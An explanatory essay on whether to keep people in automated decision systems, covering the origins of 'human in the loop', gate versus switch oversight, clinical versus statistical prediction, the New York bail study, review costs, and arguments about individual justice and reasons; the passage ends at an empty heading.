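# Removing people from automated systems or keeping a human in the loop

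## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Governments, banks and internet platforms use software to decide, or to help decide, who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and which posts stay online. These automated decision systems may use AI or simply apply fixed rules. There is pressure to remove people from them to improve accuracy, consistency and speed and to cut costs. There is also pressure to keep a person in, or to put one back, who can check a result, explain it and answer for it. People who favour keeping a person usually ask for a "human in the loop". The phrase is about half a century old, and people have used it for jobs as different as watching an autopilot, approving a missile launch, signing a refusal letter and marking an email as spam.

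### Where the phrase comes from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (such as a motor, valve, or heater) acts to reduce the difference. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle can repeat without a person, as it does with a thermostat.

Engineers later began to treat the person operating a machine as part of its control loop. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) divides 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the second, researchers tried to model the whole closed loop "containing the human operator". Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also coined the term supervisory control. In his definition, which *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes, a computer closes the control loop by itself, while one or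 more operators program it from time to time and continually receive information from it.

Much of the early work concerned undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. With one experimental arm of the period, an operator could write a short program to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was high, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button. Here "in the loop" described how the system was wired, with readings going to the person and instructions going back to the arm.

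*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Each field gave the human a different job.

In aviation, the job is to prevent unintended harm. Writers on cockpit automation saw early on that designers can choose to automate the flying, the monitoring, or both.

In the debate about weapons, the human's job is to authorise attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's part in an attack. An in-the-loop weapon fires only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires while an operator can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive used "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" where Human Rights Watch (2013) would say "on the loop". Either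 label can overstate the supervision. The military writer Peter Singer estimated that the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to veto its fire. Human Rights Watch classed the C-RAM as automatic rather than fully autonomous because the gun follows a set sequence. But the organisation's general rule was that a weapon counts as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop.

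In machine learning, the human's role is to teach a program by labeling the examples from which it learns. *Society-in-the-Loop* describes anyone who marks an email as spam as one of many humans in the loop of a learning algorithm. These people improve later classifications but do not check any individual's case.

These meanings now overlap. *AI under supervision* (2024), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, gives one definition that covers both the doctor who uses AI for a first look at an X-ray and the worker who cleans the data for such a system. With AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, a single user may do all the jobs at once. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the person who clicks "approve" is expected to prevent harm and authorise the action, and developers can use the click as training data.

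### Gates, switches and levels

A human is in the loop when the system's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, no person acts on the individual case before the output takes effect.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop depends on what would happen if the person did nothing, not on how far the person is from the process. The person is a gate if there would be no output without them, and a switch if the process would run anyway but they can redirect it. A compulsory signature is a gate even if people sign routinely. One person can also hold several positions in the same system. In their example, the driver of a partly automated car must confirm each lane change (a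 gate) and may overrule the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, covers guidelines from 2019 that draw the line elsewhere. They define human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which is only a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. Two offices could therefore both advertise a human in the loop when only one of them needs anyone to be present.

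Human review is nominal oversight when it exists on paper but the reviewer has no time, information or authority to change outcomes. This can happen whether the person must approve actions beforehand or can step in to stop the system.

Engineers have an older and more detailed vocabulary, the levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. This is a single step on the scale, but Baum and Laux point out that it changes the human's role from a gate, where the computer needs approval to act, to a switch, where the computer acts unless the human stops it.

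A single scale also hides which part of the work the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that can each be automated to a low or high degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A benefits office could use software to collect and score the records, leave the choice to a caseworker, and have a machine print and post the letter. Its level of automation would have to be described separately for each function. Parasuraman and his colleagues also cautioned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

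Organisations often treat human approval as a temporary stage. A US Air Force planning document, quoted by Human Rights Watch in 2012, expected humans to be increasingly "on the loop" rather than in it. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a similar shift to "on the loop". One interviewee wanted the energy industry to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Defence was the exception among the interviewees' fields, because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions.

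### One benefit claim under each arrangement

Suppose a woman applies for housing support. Software compares the income she declares with the wages that employers have reported, and scores the claim. The office pays claims that score above a threshold and refuses the rest. Her last employer has reported one month's wages twice, so the software scores her claim too low and the office refuses it, even though she is entitled to the money.

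The staff who prepare the past claims from which the software learns have the earliest chance to prevent this, though they will never see her name. Before the system goes into use, one of them may notice that double-reported wages keep appearing and ask the developers to add a check, which would protect every later claimant with the same problem. If nobody notices, these workers have no further opportunity to prevent it.

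A manager can also act in advance, by ruling that any claim with conflicting income figures must go to a caseworker. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. It stops the error only if the manager foresaw that kind of error. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also uses the example of conflicting income records in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says a welfare system should pick out such cases, alert a person and hand over control where necessary. But EDPS lists the belief that systems will reliably do this among the common mistakes about oversight. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, because nobody built a way for it to defer.

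With a human in the loop, no refusal goes out until a caseworker has signed it. He can open the payslips, see the duplicate and override the score, replacing the machine's output with his own decision. The claimant then loses nothing and may never hear that there was a problem. This is the best position in the sequence for saving this particular claim, provided that he has the payslips and enough time to read them. If he has neither, he will sign the refusal, and his review will have made no difference.

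With a human on the loop, the software sends the day's decisions at six in the evening unless somebody intervenes. A supervisor watches the queue and can pull a case before then, but any refusal she misses is sent. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that operators also have "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A supervisor who sees thirty refusals for former staff of the same firm could use this authority, while a caseworker who sees only one of those files would have no reason to.

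Some offices review decisions only after they take effect. An auditor checks a sample of past decisions, such as the tenth of the logs that the EDPS checklist gives as an example. A random sample of that size would miss this claim nine times out of ten. Even if the auditor finds it, the refusal is already in force, and he can change only later decisions. Baum and Laux count periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses their classification for its own study of reviewers. For the claimant, this is still full automation, because nobody acted on her case before the refusal took effect.

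If there is no audit either, the first person who can notice the mistake is the claimant, when she opens the letter. She can appeal, and an official can reverse the decision, but by then she may have missed a month's rent. Appeals also help only the people who make them, and a claimant who assumes that the computer had the right figures will not appeal.

A sensible office would combine these arrangements, but adding people does not guarantee correct decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used software with human oversight to flag possible fraud, and they wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay significant amounts, according to HIIG. Reviewers may accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence (automation bias), or lose the skill needed to dispute it.

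### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the phrase "human in the loop" for most of the systems it now describes. Their argument starts from Sheridan's diagrams. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors to the controller and instructions flow back to the actuators, so the path returns to where it began. A decision system has no such return path, so a person placed along its route is not in a loop. In the benefit case, the wage records come from employers and the declared income from the claimant, and the decision does not routinely go back to each of those sources.

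They think the error matters because "loop" also has an everyday sense. A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information and does not normally expect you to act. Someone who hears that a benefits system has a human in the loop may picture an operator who can stop it, when the person only receives a weekly report. Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", because it makes a product look good and leaves out what the person can actually do. They allow one exception, interactive machine learning, where people give feedback and the program improves with each round. This is a true loop, but its purpose is learning, not oversight, and they think such systems are nowhere near ready for consequential decisions.

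The point about wiring is hard to dispute for a one-off decision like the housing claim, where the nearest thing to a return path is an appeal, which arrives late and only if the claimant files one. The charge of humanwashing has less support. Wilson and colleagues base it on regulations, published research and the way the phrase circulates online, and leave to future work the surveys and fieldwork that would show what people "in the loop" do day to day. Baum and Laux share the complaint about the metaphor but keep the terms and base them on a causal test. For someone inspecting the benefits office, the two approaches lead to much the same questions: who sees the claim, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

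### The same choice in synthetic media

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is a realistic kind that shows a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. A publisher that uses AI to make synthetic media must choose whether to have an editor approve each item before it appears, have an editor watch the output and step in, or let the software publish alone. A platform that uses software to detect fakes has the same choice, and the software can mistakenly take down a genuine video or leave a fake one up.

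## Why remove people from decisions?

Organisations may remove people from decisions to get greater accuracy and consistency, faster decisions or lower costs. They may also want to stop officials from taking bribes, acting on prejudice or quietly changing the policy. Accuracy has been studied the longest, and much of that research predates the computer.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break the law again after release on parole. He chose 21 factors, including each man's age, the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each factor 0 or 1, and added up the points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

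Prison psychiatrists had also assessed the parolees. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every man.

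The American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. They compared clinical prediction, a specialist's informal judgement, with statistical prediction, which applies a fixed rule based on how similar cases turned out. By Meehl's count, the rule did at least as well as the specialists in all but one study, and a later critic's correction removed that exception.

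The specialists often had more information than the rule used. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using aptitude scores, school records, personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude scores and school records predicted women's grades as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's grades more accurately.

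A 1941 study of electroshock therapy suggests that the specialists went wrong in how they combined the facts. Hospital staff rated each schizophrenic patient on 30 items, some of them very impressionistic, and the researcher added up the ratings using weights she had chosen by judgement. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the total gave the right forecast 85% of the time, compared with 49% for the psychiatrists. Both methods relied on human opinion, so the total's advantage must have come from how it combined the facts. Meehl's result therefore applies mainly to that step, and an office that follows it may still need people to collect the facts.

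In 1954, Meehl was not yet willing to generalise, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). William Grove and others later tested the result on a much wider range of predictions with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They found 136 studies in which people and a mechanical rule had predicted health or behaviour for the same individuals. They counted a study as a win for the people or the rule if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

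In Grove and Meehl's early report of this work, the rule beat the specialists 64 times, tied 64 times and lost 8 times. The full version, published in 2000, has almost the same proportions. The eight losses had nothing obvious in common, and the specialists' training and experience made little difference to how well they did. The specialists had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. A separate 2006 meta-analysis, which Recht also describes, covered 48 predictions. The statistical method did better on 52% of them, the clinicians did better on 10%, and the two were about equal on 38%.

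However, nearly half of Grove's studies were ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the rule because it is usually cheaper, but that is an argument about cost, not accuracy.

### Why the formula wins on average

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score each prediction and average the scores over everyone. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 parolees have identical records and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who has only the same records predicts that 20 of them will fail. She can expect to be right 6 times among those 20 and 56 times among the other 80, for a total of 62. She can beat the rule only if she knows something that the records leave out.

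A person sometimes knows something that a statistical forecast leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person who knows about the leg will drop the 90% forecast. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he argued that someone should count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. In the studies he collected, people did not predict more accurately than statistical methods.

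Meehl limited his argument to questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read. He thought specialists were indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht points out that the range of machine-readable data has grown enormously since 1954 and now includes the free text in medical records.

Recent comparisons still have mixed results. In 2026, *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* compared a model with clinicians on babies of very low birth weight. The model scored 79 out of 100, while the clinicians' median score was 52 and their best was 60. In 2025, *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* compared a model with psychiatrists in predicting whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. The psychiatrists were right 52% of the time and the model 50%, about as accurate as a coin toss. A model cannot find a pattern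 that isn't in the data, and in a case like this accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

### The bail study

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and state law let them consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on the city's cases from 2008 to 2013. The model used facts the judge had at the hearing, such as the current charge and earlier convictions, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

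Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 fail to return to court. A model recommends releasing all 100. If the other 40 resemble the first 60, another 8 will fail to return, for a total of 20. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something outside the record, such as a remark about leaving town, so the total could be anywhere from 12 to 52.

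Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by using the near-random way in which the courts assign cases to judges. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and let the model choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. In their simulation of the whole system, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. ("Crime" here is the study's shorthand for whatever the model predicts, which at first was failure to appear in court.)

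*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the simulated policy also reduced racial disparities, and that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. These gains are large, but they come from a simulation in which the model replaces every judge, and no court has tried this.

The selective labels problem also remains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases in which judges act on information that the data do not record. For some ways of scoring mistakes, the data then support only a range of possible results for the algorithm. To get a single figure, a researcher must assume that everyone had some chance of release and that, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would have behaved if released. A judge who is good at spotting important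 facts that the data omit would violate the second assumption.

Other tools have done worse than the New York model. *Man and machine* describes a comparison in which the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, produced more misclassifications and more false alarms about reoffending than judges working alone. COMPAS, a commercial tool, was only slightly more accurate than amateurs. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The amateurs were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Unlike judges, the amateurs learned after each answer whether it was correct, and people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. Even so, a court that wants to replace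 judges on grounds of accuracy needs evidence about the tool it plans to use, not just the New York result.

### The same file, different answers

Even if people were right on average, two officials might decide the same case differently. In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors called this inconsistency "noise" and distinguished it from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction.

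Suppose five caseworkers separately work out the monthly housing support due to the same claimant, and the correct amount is $500. Their answers are $400, $450, $500, $550 and $600. The average is right, so as a group they have no bias, but the amount the claimant gets depends on which caseworker handles her file. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each error and taking the average, which here gives 5,000. A formula that always awards $530 is biased, because it overpays every time, but its average squared error is only 900. In general, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise (the variation between answers, measured as a standard deviation). An office can therefore reduce its average squared error by using a slightly biased formula if its staff disagree enough.

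*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the bail study, makes the same case for courts. The model gives consistent results from the relevant facts. A judge may also react to a defendant's demeanour, so it is less clear how consistent judges are with one another, or how consistent each judge is across defendants.

Consistent software also repeats its mistakes. In the housing claim, the software that counted one month's wages twice would do so for every claimant whose employer made the same mistake, while a few of the caseworkers might have noticed. Some software isn't consistent either. A language model that picks its words partly at random can give two different answers to the same file.

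An office could also reduce noise without removing anyone, by having several people judge each case and averaging their answers. In the example, the five caseworkers' answers average exactly $500, but the office has to pay five people to judge one case.

### Prejudice, favours and bribes

Discretion lets an official help a friend or punish someone he dislikes. Burgess hoped his tally would make parole fairer and less political, as well as more accurate. Replacing personal judgement with a fixed procedure is also an old ideal in science. Historians call it mechanical objectivity.

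One argument for removing people from decisions is that it reduces opportunities for bribery. A clerk who can approve a permit can sell the approval. If software approves every application that meets a published rule, the applicant has no clerk to pay. The people who enter the data or set the threshold for approval can still take bribes, but fewer people have something to sell, and a log of changes to the threshold is easier to inspect than the motives behind thousands of separate decisions.

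Some evidence suggests that judges' errors follow patterns. In a later study of New York bail decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk defendants pose given their characteristics. Those characteristics include race, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

The main reply is that a model learns from records made by people, so it can repeat their past prejudice. Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an analysis of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. The tool's overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not arrested again, it had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. That label could lead to higher bail, detention before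 trial or a longer sentence.

Leaving race out of the data does not prevent a risk tool from being racially biased. These tools usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, members of that group will have longer records and will appear more likely to reoffend.

A fixed score at least lets its designers estimate racial differences in its recommendations before anyone uses it. New York's later pretrial tool gives defendants up to 25 points on eight factors. Its creators projected that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7% of Black defendants, 89.7% of Hispanic defendants and 90.7% of white defendants, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. Critics can argue about whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable. Measuring the same gap for a group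 of judges would mean waiting for them to decide thousands of cases.

### Reviewers with goals of their own

An organisation may also want to remove reviewers because they change its policy. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines this in a public employment service. Senior officials choose an algorithm that recommends which jobseekers should get training. They may want it to raise employment overall and to help groups that employers have neglected. Caseworkers around the country then make the final decisions.

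Senior officials who let caseworkers change an algorithm's recommendations face what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests or information. A caseworker may care most about the person in front of her, share the prejudice that the policy was supposed to counter, or not know what the officials wanted. If she can change any recommendation, the officials no longer control the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that officials who ignore these changes can choose the wrong algorithm even when caseworkers may change only a small, fixed share of recommendations. One remedy is to choose the algorithm that gives the best result under the most damaging changes caseworkers could make.

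A simulation on 506 records from a public dataset of Boston house prices illustrates the problem. The designers' policy balanced accuracy against two measures of fairness. When simulated reviewers changed recommendations to match the recorded outcomes, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but both fairness measures got worse because the records were biased. A conscientious reviewer who corrected apparent mistakes would therefore have undone part of the policy.

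The reasoning is more convincing than the numbers. No real caseworkers took part, and the task was to say whether house prices were above or below the median, so accuracy of 45% to 55% is about what guessing would achieve. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling reviewers what the policy is for, limiting what they may change and examining why they depart from recommendations. They do not conclude that caseworkers should be removed, but an organisation that finds these measures too difficult has a reason to remove them. Its policy then needs to be right, because nobody will be left to soften it in individual cases.

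### What a review costs

Software can score a claim in well under a second, at any hour, and its running costs rise slowly with the number of claims. A human reviewer needs minutes for each claim. As automated scoring gets cheaper, human review makes up a larger share of the total cost.

*Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for business leaders by the consulting firm McKinsey, puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running an AI customer-service agent in banking. It puts tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, at "frequently" 20 to 25%. The guide gives no sample of banks and no method for these shares, so they are a consultancy's rule of thumb. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, presents the oversight figure as a McKinsey finding, which overstates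 the evidence for it.

The percentage also leaves out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so a bank that dropped oversight would save less than 70% of its total bill. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the work. For customer onboarding in banks, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of the agents' runs.

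Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how many errors it prevents and how much each error would have cost. In an invented example, an office makes 100,000 decisions a year with software that gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewing each decision costs $3. The reviewers correct 40% of the software's errors (their catch rate) and change 0.5% of its correct outputs for the worse (their wrongful override rate).

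The software makes 4,000 errors, and the reviewers correct 1,600 of them. They also wrongly change 480 of the 96,000 correct decisions. Review therefore prevents a net 1,120 errors and costs $300,000, or about $268 for each error prevented. If an error costs the office less than that, it would spend less by accepting the extra errors than by paying reviewers.

Now suppose the software can pick out the riskiest 10% of decisions, and half of all its errors are among them. The office could review only those:

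| Decisions reviewed | Cost | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net errors prevented | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $300,000 | 1,600 | 480 | 1,120 | about $268 |
| Riskiest 10,000 | $30,000 | 800 | 40 | 760 | about $39 |
| Other 90,000 | $270,000 | 800 | 440 | 360 | $750 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth of decisions prevents about two thirds as many errors as reviewing all of them, for a tenth of the money. Reviewing every decision costs an average of $268 per error prevented, but once the office reviews the riskiest tenth, reviewing the rest costs about $750 for each additional error prevented. Extending review to those decisions pays only if an error costs more than that.

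Better software further strengthens the case for removal. If the software's error rate fell to 1%, the reviewers would correct 400 of its 1,000 errors and spoil 495 of its 99,000 correct decisions. The office would then make more mistakes with reviewers than without them, so the case for removing them would hold even if they were unpaid. With these catch and override rates, reviewers add more mistakes than they fix once the software's error rate falls below about 1.2%. The result depends heavily on the two rates, which an office would have to measure among its own staff. It also depends on the software correctly identifying risky decisions, and it might not have identified the double-counted wages in the housing claim as a risk.

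Swedish breast screening is an example of sorting cases by risk. Two radiologists usually read every scan. In a trial of 105,934 women, half had their scans read this way, and for the other half an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and highlighted suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without. The screening may have missed these cancers. The trial is strong evidence for removing the second reader from most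 scans, but it did not test full automation, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

### Who gets the savings?

The break-even calculation uses a single figure for the cost of an error, but the organisation that pays for review may bear only a small part of that cost. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the benefits office $30 in paperwork and the claimant $800 in late fees and lost rent. Even among the riskiest claims, the office would spend $39 on review to prevent each $30 error, so it drops review altogether. With the claimant's loss included, an error costs $830, enough to justify reviewing every claim.

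A related objection is that automation can take work from people while adding little productivity. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for a firm to adopt but hardly more productive than the people it replaces. If a reviewer costs $3 a case and a software check of the same quality costs $2.90, the firm saves ten cents a case by switching, and the reviewer loses $3 worth of work. Automation that raises productivity a great deal can create new jobs elsewhere through lower prices and higher demand, but a saving of ten cents will not create many.

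The objection is strongest where people and software perform about equally, as they did in nearly half of Grove's studies, and the organisation's main gain is a smaller payroll. It does not apply to every case of removal. If the results of the New York simulation held in practice, fewer people would be in jail with no increase in crime, a benefit far greater than any saving on judges' salaries.

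## Why keep people in decisions?

Some arguments for keeping a person in a decision are about results. The person may catch a mistake or cope with a case that the software handles badly. These arguments get weaker as software improves, and an office can test them by counting errors. Other arguments would still apply even if the software were more accurate than the person, because they are about how an office should treat people and who should answer for what it does.

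### Facts the software never had

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check using web data wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to investigate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes the story from data scientist Cathy O'Neil and considers it perhaps the most powerful example of what people fear from machine decisions.

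A model can also be wrong about a whole group. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied software that sorted pneumonia patients by risk. It classed patients with asthma as low-risk because past records showed they had done well, but that was because doctors had given them much better care than other patients. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, point out that relying on the software alone would have risked disaster, since a hospital might have withheld the care that kept these patients safe. A doctor who knows why they did well can see the problem, but she needs to see it only once, when the developers build the model. The example therefore supports having experts examine the software at least as much as having them review each patient.

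New circumstances are a stronger reason to have a person decide individual cases. Suppose a factory closes and pays its workers three months' wages on the last day. Software that treats the payment as a high monthly income will refuse their claims for housing support. A caseworker who has heard about the closure can consider what the income limit is for and decide accordingly. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains, drawing on earlier research, that officials can reflect on a case while they decide it, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it already has and is corrected only afterwards. Developers could add a rule about closures next year, but this year's claimants would already have gone without housing support.

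Like Meehl's broken leg case, these examples prove that people sometimes catch errors that software misses, but not that people catch more errors than they introduce.

### A better machine instead

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the right response to a faulty tool is usually a better tool. European law already gives people a limited right to avoid wholly automated decisions, and he considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not individual enough, and harm to society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. Instead, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination, and which people could enforce in court.

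Huq limits his argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to predict well, such as welfare, bail and some parts of sentencing. It leaves out many matters that courts now settle by trial. According to *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic 2024 essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, Huq also accepts that machines may be worse than people at making fundamental value choices.

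Insisting that people make the decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look were right far less often.

Huq's reply to arguments about results is hard to refute in principle, because any mistake a reviewer corrects is one that better software might avoid. It is less helpful to someone who needs a decision now. A right to a better machine is useful only after somebody has discovered that the present one is bad, and in Taylor's case it took a person looking at her file to discover that.

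### Each case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Statistical software works by generalising, so in his view it can't provide this kind of justice, however low its error rate. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related argument about courts. She considers predictive algorithms incompatible with the law's commitment to evaluating the individual, because they draw their authority from patterns in whole populations.

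Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 30 of them would reoffend if released. If a parole board refuses to release any of them and one man asks what he did to deserve this, the board can honestly answer only that too many people with records like his have reoffended. A more accurate model would put him in a smaller group, but the answer would still be about what other people did.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that the COMPAS score the trial court had used came from statistics about other people. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* recounts that the state's supreme court rejected the objection, reasoning that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information". But the court also ruled that a score cannot be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

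Judges generalise too. A judge with twenty years on the bench has formed views, based on other defendants, about what sort of person turns up for trial. She differs from an automated system in degree, but the difference matters because she can listen to something she has never come across before and let it change her mind.

Binns adds that individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, since an official who bends a rule for one claimant treats her better than the next. Binns also notes that it can reach people unequally. The hypothetical office in the discussion of costs saved most of its money by reviewing only the riskiest tenth of its decisions. On Binns's view, the other 90,000 people got no individual justice, which a calculation of cost per error prevented leaves out.

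### Dignity and reasons

Many people find it degrading to have a machine rank them. Huq replies that human officials can degrade people too. In passages that The Regulatory Review quotes, he describes officials in busy welfare and criminal systems who may air a person's failings in public, then judge her in a hurry or out of dislike. A machine has no opinion of the person it ranks. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact is a habit the next generation won't share, and that it may now be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

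Coglianese adds that some people already prefer machines. He reports that customers who have used eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about government, because people claiming benefits, unlike eBay customers, can't go elsewhere if they are dissatisfied.

Protecting dignity may also require less than having a person make the decision. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a family who were upset when a patient learned from a "robot" that he was dying. The robot was a screen on wheels through which a human doctor was speaking by video link. A person had made the medical judgement, and the harm came from how the news was delivered. An office that takes this seriously should have someone deliver bad news in person, and it could do so even if software had made the decision.

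The argument that people are owed reasons is stronger. A claimant who knows why she lost can check the grounds and dispute them. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons. For example, the police stop people without explanation, and the US Supreme Court usually doesn't say why it refuses to hear an appeal. But the law's acceptance of those practices doesn't make it acceptable to stop someone's help with rent without giving a reason.

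Software can give reasons if its designers keep it simple. Burgess's tally of 21 factors would be easier to explain to a prisoner than a psychiatrist's impression. When Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers, 20 cared about the basis on which a city would accuse someone of renting illegally, and wanted to know which rule the owner had broken. One asked how a neighbour's complaint and a flat of 35 square metres could prove anything. A city could answer most such questions with a plain set of rules. But if the owner then offers an explanation that no designer foresaw, a person still has to decide whether it is a good one.

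### Someone to answer for it

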